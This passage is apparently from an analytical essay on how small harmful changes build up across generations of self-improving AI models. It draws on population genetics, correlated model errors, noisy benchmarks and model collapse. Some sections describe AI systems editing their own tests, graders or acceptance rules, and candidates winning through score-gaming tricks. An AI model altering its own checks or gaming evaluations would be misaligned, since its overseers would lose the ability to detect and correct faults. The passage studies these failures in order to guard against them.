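| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

*Probability that at least one parent holds the item.*

The bottom row also covers the earlier example of five reserve lines that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing. With a correlation of 0.6, all five fail in 6% of cases, compared with one in 100,000 if they failed independently, and adding more lines hardly lowers that 6%. The reserve still helps, since a single line fails in 10% of cases, but the benefit is much smaller than it would be with independent failures.

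In the top row, where the item is rare, extra parents still help. The probability that at least one parent holds it rises from 22% with five parents towards 46% with very many. The effective number doesn't reflect this. Five lines at 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent ones, which would give a 14% chance of holding the rare item and a 3% chance that all the reserve lines fail. The 14% is too pessimistic and the 3% too optimistic, so a developer has to calculate the outcome that matters directly.

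### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority becomes very small.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million further tests and compared every output with that of a trusted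 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The students had made similar mistakes separately. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson identified in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so being taught together does not explain these faults.

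Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had misdescribed their work, which tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Their original paper had already said that the method might work with more versions, and had warned that the result came from one small problem.

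Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI systems. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

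That excess, a factor of 3.7, is hard to compare with the students' factor of ten because one poor program failed 10,469 times, which raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the researchers counted 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

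Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Even so, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The poor program accounts for more than half of the individual failures, so much of this gain came from outvoting it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three members shared a fault. Several lines can therefore protect well against one unusually bad line but poorly against a mistake that most of them make.

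### Errors that language models share

The largest comparison of language models' errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

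Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree on them more often than by chance. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared company and architecture.

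Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. The measure is zero when two models agree only as often as their accuracies would predict, and it rises as their mistakes coincide. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

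If this continues, lines will become less useful as checks on one another as they improve. Shared mistakes can also affect the evaluator when it is itself a model. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model acting as judge marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51% correct and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Such a judge could favour a worse line because that line makes the same mistakes as the judge.

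Kim and colleagues also report a correlation that can be used in the formula for the effective number. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and counted each model's difference from a human rating as its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, any number of models would count as at most about 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because such ratings are subjective and an odd human rating counts as an error for every model.

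In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that count above about 2.6.

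All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. With independent judges of the same individual accuracies, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies did not remove the correlation. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and a panel with one judge from each company had an effective number of only 1.93. Some of the disputed items may have no single right answer, which would make the models look more wrong than they were. Yet even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges had an effective number of only 2.67.

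The effective number of models is similar or lower on other tasks. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages had a correlation of about 0.52 and counted as 1.6 independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

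The forecasting figure probably overstates how many flaws the models share. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who sensibly give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

These correlations are all between mistakes on set tasks. The case for many lines depends on how correlated the harmful changes they inherit are, and that correlation may be higher or lower. It is probably highest for faults that arose before the lines separated.

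### Traits that pass through data

Branches can also come to share a fault after they separate, if one trains on data that another produced. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a form of this called subliminal learning, in which a trait can pass between models built on the same base even when the data seem unrelated to that trait.

In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model then trains on the remaining answers. It never sees the instruction about cats, but after training it may name the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

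A developer inspecting these data would find no fault to remove. If harmful traits passed between lines just as easily, lines that exchanged training data would be less separate than they looked.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, showed that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the trait was passed on only when this set was neither too small nor too large, and it was not passed on when they trained the whole model.

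The effect also depended on the standing instructions the student saw. Before training, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none.

This makes accidental transfer between lines less likely, especially when developers train whole models, but does not rule it out. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Nief and colleagues studied only models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. Ordinary faults, such as wrong facts in generated text, can spread without such a hidden channel.

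### Why the two counts differ

The two effective numbers are not interchangeable. Ten identical copies of a model have perfectly correlated errors, so statistically they count as one. But if a developer builds ten successors and picks each one's parent at random from the ten copies, the effective population size is 10. A harmful change that then arises in one of the ten has only a limited chance of taking over.

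Conversely, ten models with unrelated errors count statistically as ten, but if the developer restarts every line from the best of them, the effective population size for that step is one. Right after the restart, the statistical count is also one, because all ten lines carry the same model. In general, a small effective population size makes lines more alike because their common ancestors are more recent. Kohli's panel shows that errors can also correlate strongly among models from separate developers.

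The figure of 1.6 therefore does not belong in the formula for fixation. It measures how much independent evidence ten lines provide about one kind of error at one moment, and it cannot exceed 1/r. Effective population size concerns inheritance over generations and has no such limit.

The effective population size also depends on what is drifting. In Gilestro's simplest model, each generation of a single line trains on examples that the previous generation produced, and these examples are the "individuals" in the population. With 200 examples per generation, the line loses on average 1/200 of the remaining variety in its knowledge each generation, and half the variety is gone after about 138 generations. The line has only one model at any moment, but its knowledge drifts like a population of 200. Adding a second line that exchanged nothing with the first would double the number of models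 without slowing the loss in either line.

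## The argument from biology, premise by premise

The inference from small populations to self-improving AI rests on five premises:

1. Each version inherits changes from the one before it.
2. Most of these changes do a little harm.
3. Selection misses some of the harmful ones.
4. A line cannot recover what it has lost.
5. Extra lines strengthen selection or provide a reserve.

All five describe a small population of clones fairly well. For AI, each needs some correction, and the premise about selection holds up best.

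### Each version inherits changes

Faults can pass from one AI model to the next even when a developer trains every model from scratch and discards the previous model's weights, because a new model still learns from data, rewards and tests that its predecessors helped to produce. Faults can pass in the same way if advanced AIs design successors that have little in common with their parents after a single generation, a possibility Harris (2026) raises in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

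OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality produced only 2.5% of all answers but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality. Some model-written answers were then used as training data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

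*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar faults in successive versions do not prove that one passed the fault to the next, because both may have been exposed to the same cause. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the faulty reward, so the reward may have affected it directly as well as through the data. In either case, the fault was in the material that one generation left for the next. The premise therefore holds, though a developer who finds a bad reward can delete it, while a clone cannot edit its genome.

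### Most changes do a little harm

This premise fits AI worst. Mutations are random, so most of those that have any effect are harmful. But an AI system proposes a change because it predicts an improvement, and a developer can discard proposals that fail. Harris therefore replaces the random walk of the biological models with a directed tree, in which each program designs its possible successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets.

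Random changes to software would mostly be fatal. Harris notes that nearly all the programs that fit in a terabyte of memory crash or run forever without producing a result, and the copying errors in Hintze's experiment were all lethal. Lethal errors cannot accumulate, so random corruption is a poor source of the small inherited defects that a ratchet depends on.

Deliberate changes are a more plausible source of errors because they have side effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews several cases. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. Others found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Geneticists call the corresponding effect hitchhiking. In an asexual genome, a harmful mutation can spread along with a helpful one because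 offspring inherit both.

In Haigh's model, every mutation affects the same quantity, fitness, so a large enough gain could make up for any loss. An AI system has many traits that its makers care about separately. Suppose each new version gains 0.5 points on a coding test and loses 0.2 points on a truthfulness test, so the total rises every time. After 50 versions, the system has gained 25 points in coding and lost 10 in truthfulness, and its better coding does not correct its false statements.

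Deliberate design doesn't guarantee progress either. In Harris's model, a single chain of programs can have any sequence of fitness values, including one that falls towards zero. Harris's proof that fitness reaches its maximum relies on an added condition about programs that preserve copies of themselves.

So the premise has to change. Most changes to an AI system may well be improvements, but an improvement can have a small harmful side effect, and these can build up while the system's main scores rise.

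### Selection misses some of the harmful ones

Selection fails to remove mutations whose harm falls below a threshold called the drift barrier, which depends on population size. A developer choosing between two versions of an AI faces a similar threshold, but it depends on the tests, because the randomness comes from noise in the scores rather than luck in reproduction.

Suppose a version that correctly answers 80% of some kind of question takes a test of 1,000 fresh questions. The standard error, the typical distance between its score and its true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. If the next version takes its own test of 1,000 fresh questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, or about 1.8 points.

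Suppose each version is really 0.2 points worse than the one before it, a loss of one ninth of the standard error. A developer who keeps a new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one will still keep it about 46% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two were equally good.

| True loss | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 points | 46% | 36% | 13% |
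| 1 point | 29% | 4% | effectively zero |
| 2 points | 13% | 0.02% | effectively zero |
| 5 points | 0.3% | effectively zero | effectively zero |

*Approximate chance that a worse version scores at least as well as its predecessor, at about 80% accuracy.*

The test stops large losses but lets small ones through, much as selection does in a small population. Many real tests have fewer than 1,000 questions. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164, and SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, has 500. *evalci* (2026) warns that even with a few thousand questions, a two-point gap between models is often too small to distinguish from noise.

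Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. Kaplan asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. With 1,000 questions per version, that rise is only about 1.4 standard errors, so a developer could easily dismiss a doubling of the rate as noise.

### Comparing with a stored ancestor

A developer can find small losses by comparing the current version with a distant ancestor as well as with its predecessor. In the example, the gap between the original and current versions grows by 0.2 points per version, while the standard error stays at about 1.8 points. By the usual standard, a difference counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 3.5 points here. The accumulated loss reaches that level after about 18 versions.

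At that point a single test still has only an even chance of detecting the loss, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. An 80% chance requires a loss of about 5 points, which takes 25 versions to build up. To have an even chance of detecting a one-step loss of 0.2 points, the developer would need about 300,000 questions for each version. Comparing versions 18 steps apart helps as much as making the test 300 times larger, because the loss grows with every version, while noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

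Giving both versions the same questions also helps, because neither can get an easier test by luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when the questions are shared, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to that of a single score. In the example, this would lower the standard error to about 1.3 points and bring detection forward to about the 13th version.

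Much of the remaining noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging several answers reduces it. Wang estimates that a difference between two models on HumanEval has to reach 11 points to count as real if the analysis doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. Accounting for this lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging answers as well lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

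To test a version and its ancestor on the same questions, a developer needs the ancestor itself, not only a record of its old score. The developer can then write new questions, which no version can have learned in training, and test both on them.

Medicine has the same problem with successive comparisons. Regulators may approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is not much worse than the current standard. Drug B may pass against A, C against B and D against C, even though D is clearly worse than A. Researchers call this bio-creep. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends using one high-quality comparison drug throughout.

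How often this happens depends on where the new drugs come from. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated sequences of one placebo-controlled trial followed by ten trials that each compared a new drug with an approved one. When each drug's effect stayed constant and the new drugs came from a fixed pool, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of sequences, and usually in fewer than 1%.

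An AI line is more like another of their simulations, in which each new drug was on average slightly weaker than the current standard and the share of patients who could benefit fell from trial to trial. An ineffective drug won approval in 23% of these sequences, compared with none when the new drugs came from a fixed pool. The figure rose to 44% when the analysis ignored uncertainty about the standard drug's effect. Bio-creep is therefore a much greater danger when each candidate starts from the last one approved, as a new version of an AI system does.

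For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* (2026) recommends basing the acceptable loss partly on the reference drug's original placebo-controlled trials. AI developers can go further and run the original version again. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built a related check into a self-improvement loop. They measure how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the initial model, and stop the loop if the distance passes a threshold. A large change therefore shows up even if it built up through many small steps. They tested the check only on a model that revised its answers without retraining, so it is untested on inherited changes in weights.

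Neither kind of comparison protects a trait that nobody tests. OpenAI learned of the goblins from user complaints about the model's manner and from a safety researcher who had noticed them, not from a drop in a benchmark score.

A developer can also test the right trait under the wrong conditions. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, which is the default, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A developer who tested only the default setting would have seen no difference from the ancestor, no matter how many questions they asked.

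### A line cannot recover what it has lost

For software, this premise fails whenever somebody has kept the earlier version. A developer can copy a file exactly, check that the copy is identical and restart from it years later. One stored file preserves the best version as reliably as a large population does in Haigh's model, because the file doesn't need to reproduce to survive.

Some self-improving systems already keep many lines. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier variants from which new branches can start.

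Stored versions also help a developer find out when a fault arose, because a test invented today can be run on all of them. If a single change introduced the fault and every later version has it, the developer can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Six tests can find the change among 64 versions. A gradual loss has no single starting point, but the same tests would show how it progressed.

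Restoring an old version discards the improvements made since. In the example, a developer who notices the loss at the 18th version and returns to the original regains 3.6 points but gives up 18 versions of improvements. Many developers would prefer to keep the damaged version and try to retrain the lost skill.

Restoration can also be incomplete. Gong and colleagues describe how a flawed record of one task might become a reusable skill, then training data, then part of several later models. Deleting the original record would leave all of these in place. They recommend tracking what each accepted change derives from, so that a developer can isolate and retest everything affected by a fault. Even a complete restoration does not undo what a faulty version has already done in the world.

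Dormant errors are the most serious obstacle. If a developer stores the last ten versions and an error stays hidden for twelve, every stored version contains it. Keeping all versions solves this only for errors that arose after the first version. Organisms also carry dormant damage, such as recessive mutations that do harm only when both copies of a gene have them. But other members of the population usually still have the healthy gene, whereas a single line of AI has no other members.

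The goblins are a small example of how an error can reach a new model before its cause is found. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the faulty reward, and the company did not restart the training. The habit remained in the model, and OpenAI added a standing instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

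### Damage to the checks themselves

Exact copies and repeatable tests help AI resist slow decay better than an organism can, but AI can also change its own checks, which makes it more vulnerable than an organism in that respect.

A mutation can damage the machinery that copies and repairs a cell's DNA, and so raise the rate of further mutations. But no mutation can change the criterion of natural selection, which is whether an organism leaves descendants. A self-modifying AI system, by contrast, may be able to edit its own tests, its rule for accepting changes and its store of earlier versions.

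*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if a revised system chooses later successors, any guarantee that held for the previous system's choices needs checking again. In Gong and colleagues' example of a coding agent, an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but a change that lets new skills bypass the security checks can affect many later updates, even if it is only a line or two of code.

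The worked example shows how a changing evaluator can conceal a loss. Suppose an AI grader marks the answers, and each generation also revises the grader, which becomes lenient enough to add 0.2 points to any version's score. After 18 versions, the expected scores are:

| | Original grader | Grader after 18 revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original version | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| 18th later version | 76.4 | 80.0 |

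Marking both versions with the same grader shows a loss of 3.6 points, whichever grader is used. A developer who only compares the latest score with the one on file would miss this loss, because both scores are 80.0. Gong and colleagues recommend rescoring saved versions in this way to separate changes in the system from changes in the evaluator. Kaplan similarly says that an AI judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any part of the change.

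A grader that learns from the newer versions' outputs may develop such a blind spot and become lenient only towards those versions' typical mistakes. The loss would then show only in the left-hand column. So a developer should store the old grader along with the old model.

These safeguards work only if the system cannot alter them. Gong and colleagues argue that any change to an evaluator should need approval from an authority that the change cannot modify or replace. They add that a second model is not an independent check if it shares the first one's blind spots. Separate lines offer no protection here if they all depend on one set of testing code that any of them can edit.

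### Extra lines strengthen selection or provide a reserve

Extra versions can strengthen selection, but how much they help depends on how noisy the tests are. Suppose a developer builds several successors to each version, tests them all, and continues from the one with the highest score. The successors' true accuracy averages 0.2 points below their parent's, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With perfect tests, four successors would be enough to stop the decline, because the best of four would on average be about as good as the parent. With noisy tests, a version often gets the highest score by luck when another is more accurate.

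| Questions per successor | Successors needed to stop the decline |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | several billion |
| 10,000 | about 50 |
| 30,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 6 |
| Perfect test | 4 |

*Assuming accuracy near 80%, bell-shaped variation and separate questions for each successor.*

If each of ten successors is tested on 1,000 questions, choosing the best one recovers only about 0.05 of the 0.2 points lost. The winner would still score about two points above the group's average, which could easily be mistaken for progress. Testing all the successors on the same questions would roughly halve the number of questions needed but would not change the general pattern. The successors can all be siblings within one line, so this calculation is not a reason to keep separate lines.

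More candidates can make the result worse when the evaluator rewards the wrong thing. Gong and colleagues give the example of two proposed updates, one leading to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. An evaluator that always picks the second raises the rate ten percentage points above the average of the two. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of containing a trick that earns the top score, the winner relies on such a trick 10% of the time with one candidate, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

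An active line is less useful as a reserve than a stored copy because it keeps accumulating damage. If the main line has lost 3.6 points after 18 versions, a parallel line that has also gone through 18 versions has probably lost about as much, while a stored copy of the original has lost nothing.

An independent line does have one advantage over stored copies of the first line. Every stored copy contains any error that was present from the start, but an independent line may lack that error, and a difference in behaviour between the two lines may reveal it. The strong correlations that Kohli and others found between different companies' models limit this advantage.

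### Other uses of the same budget

Five lines cost roughly five times as much to build as one. The same money could pay for better tests, storing and retesting old versions, or slower, more careful change.

Larger tests may well take less computing than extra lines. Giving two versions 300,000 questions each requires 600,000 answers. Building four extra versions takes more computing than that if each one takes more than 150,000 answers would. Any large model should easily meet this condition if the questions are short. But good questions are scarcer than computing time, and nobody has 300,000 realistic software problems with reliable solutions. Asking each question several times and comparing new versions with old ones make better use of the questions that exist.

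Kaplan found that most of the noise in these behavioural tests came from the tested model's variability and little from the AI judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge would. Past a certain point, though, a developer gains more by testing new traits and new conditions, such as running the model with reasoning switched off, than by measuring familiar traits more precisely.

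Stored versions are the cheapest of these protections. They need disk space, software that can still run them, and some computing time for retests. They protect well against slow losses in anything the developer can measure, and they let the developer run new tests on older versions.

Slower change can help in two ways. If a developer makes fewer changes, fewer side effects enter the line, just as a lower mutation rate delays mutational meltdown. If it makes the same changes but waits longer between versions, dormant faults have more time to appear before a successor inherits them. If OpenAI had found the faulty reward before GPT-5.5 began training, it could have removed the reward in time. Both approaches slow progress, which a developer with close competitors may be unwilling to accept.

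It therefore makes sense for a single developer with a fixed budget to spend first on stored versions and graders that the system cannot alter, then on larger and broader tests, and only then on a second line. That order changes if the main fear is an error present from the start. The stored versions would contain it, and more test questions of the same kind would probably miss it, so a line built by different people from different data becomes worth its much higher price.

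## Training on model output: does having several models slow the loss?

Researchers know most about model collapse, the decline in quality that occurs when each model in an AI line learns from text or images that its predecessor produced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in *Nature* in 2024. As *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts, they distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output becomes narrow and stops resembling the original data. The collapse was severe when model output replaced all the training data in every generation, but the damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original data.

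Model collapse is a capability loss. It shows how a line forgets, but says little about whether its goals change.

### Why retraining behaves like drift

In Gilestro's simplest model, an AI model's knowledge is a list of items, each with some probability of appearing in its output. Its successor is trained on n examples drawn at random from that output, and gives each item a probability equal to its frequency in those examples. This is the same random sampling that causes drift in a small population, which population geneticists call the Wright-Fisher model, with training examples in place of organisms.

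An item that makes up a share p of the parent's output is missing from all n examples with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 200 examples, an item that makes up 10% of the output is almost never missing, but an item at 1% is missing 13% of the time, and an item at 0.1% is missing 82% of the time. The successor cannot produce an item it never saw, so the line loses it permanently.

Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two items drawn from a model's output differ. Two draws from the successor come from the same training example with probability 1/n, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the parent. On average, each generation therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of the previous generation's diversity, and after t generations the remaining share is

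(1 − 1/n)<sup>t</sup>

With n = 200 and t = 500, about 8% is left.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves the same correspondence for the simplest text model, which records only how often each word occurs. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested it on models that predict each word from the two before it. The first model was trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one on the same amount of its predecessor's output. After twelve generations, only 20% of the original rare words remained in the training text. In the same test with *Moby-Dick*, 18% remained. A calculation of drift from word frequencies alone, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the share of surviving rare words to within three percentage points at every generation.

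In Gilestro's simulations, lost items stayed lost once a population had begun to treat its own collapsed output as the standard to learn from. This resembles Muller's ratchet, but Gilestro concedes that the model reproduces only the ratchet's irreversibility, not its mutational mechanism. Items disappear from the list but no new harmful ones arise, so the formula gives the rate of forgetting and can't be used to estimate how fast new faults would build up in a self-improving line.

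### How much real data stops the loss

Real data can restore what drift removes, much as immigrants bring lost variants back to an island. Suppose a developer adds m fresh real examples in each generation to the n that come from the parent model. Diversity then settles at a steady level. When m is much smaller than n, Gilestro's formula for this level simplifies to

2m / (2m + 1)

of the diversity in the real data. One real example per generation keeps two-thirds of it, and ten keep 95%.

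Surprisingly, diversity depends on the number of fresh real examples in each generation, m, and not on the size of the training set, n. If we trace the ancestry of two examples from the current training set, then in each earlier generation they share a parent with probability of about 1/n, and one of them is a fresh real example with probability of about 2m/n. Diversity depends on which happens first, and the probability that it is the real example is 2m/(2m + 1). A larger training set makes the real examples a smaller share of the total, but it also slows drift in the same proportion, so n cancels out.

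This describes overall diversity, which depends mostly on common items. Keeping a particular rare item takes far more real data, because that item must appear among the m examples.

| Real examples per generation | Overall diversity kept | Chance of including an item found once in 1,000 examples | Chance of including an item found once in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
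| 10 | 95% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | nearly 100% | 63% |

*Assuming that each generation also has far more examples from the parent model.*

A line with ten real examples per generation would look healthy by the overall measure while losing most of its rare knowledge. Real data also protect only the subjects they cover. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and used all the real examples on one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same number of real examples covered all ten.

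The importance of the count is also worrying, because it means a developer can't rely on a large training set to dilute a small number of bad examples. Gilestro cites experiments in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest.

Keeping an item in circulation is also a much lower standard than matching a model trained entirely on real data. *Context Collapse* reports a proof that synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even when it makes up only 0.1% of the set. For one kind of statistical regression, the best share of real data is about 60%. Gilestro attributes this to regression weighing every example equally, whereas the drift model tracks only which items survive.

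### Where trained networks depart from the formula

Neural networks do not copy frequencies exactly. When Gilestro ran several small networks through the same loop, two that generate sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data. They collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts, but they also produced false items. An image generator produced its most common outputs too often and collapsed faster than predicted.

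The image generator was trained on handwritten digits in three stroke thicknesses, which made thirty kinds of image. After fifteen generations of training only on the previous generation's images, it produced a single blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10% of each generation's training data, all thirty kinds survived. The exact model had needed about 5% real data to keep 95% of its diversity.

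Counting the surviving kinds of item can overstate how well a network that invents items is doing, because the network may still produce every kind but in badly wrong proportions. In one sequence generator, adding real data did not consistently raise this count. Gilestro therefore measured how far the network's whole distribution was from the true one, and by that measure more real data always helped.

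Le found a larger departure from drift in OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model. Each generation started from the original pretrained weights and was fine-tuned on the previous generation's output. After ten generations the training text still contained 59% of the rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift. The most likely reason is that restarting from the original weights kept restoring words that the line would otherwise have lost. The model still got worse at predicting human text, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 47 to 102. When 30% of the training text was fresh human writing, perplexity levelled off at 56.

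### Keeping old data and checking new data

A developer can keep the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding each generation's output to the existing training data instead of replacing that data. In Le's experiment, a line that kept all its past text still had every rare word after twelve generations, and its perplexity on the Darwin text rose by a factor of 1.3 instead of 7.7. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists accumulating data among the established remedies.

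The share of real data in an accumulating training set keeps shrinking, to about a tenth after ten generations. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why a shrinking share can still keep correcting a line's errors, provided it does not shrink too quickly. In the paper's simple model, each successor learns from a mixture of outside data and its predecessor's output, and an outside share α removes a fraction α of the existing error. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining error after t steps is 1/(t + 1) of the original, which falls towards zero. If the share instead starts at 1/2 and halves each time, about 29% of the original error remains forever. The calculation ignores sampling noise.

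Even when data accumulates, the model declines slowly if the developer can train only on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined a Llama model's skills on school mathematics problems before and after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data. The training strengthened skills the model already had and weakened those it was poor at, which an average score could easily hide.

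Old knowledge also goes out of date. Le created 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between generations. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights remembered more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. A store of old training data probably has the same drawback.

Another remedy is to check the model's output before training a successor on it. Le lists programs that verify correctness among the remedies that work, because they add information the model lacks. But a filter can easily select for the wrong thing. In one of Le's tests on the Darwin text, a filter favoured generated text that looked most probable when judged against a reserved part of the book. Only 2% of the rare words survived twelve generations, compared with 20% when Le kept a random half of the output. Although the filter used real human text, it favoured typical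 text, which works against rare words. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56% of them but raised perplexity 12-fold, more than using no filter did.

Such filters play the same role as evaluators in self-improving lines, and they can speed up the decay they are meant to stop. Zenil and colleagues add that when one family of models produces the proposals, targets and judgements, a rising score may reflect only growing agreement among the models.

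### Hodel and West's experiment with several models

All these remedies work within a single line. Hodel and West (2025) provide the most direct evidence that having more models also helps. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, they compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models, with the total amount of training data held fixed.

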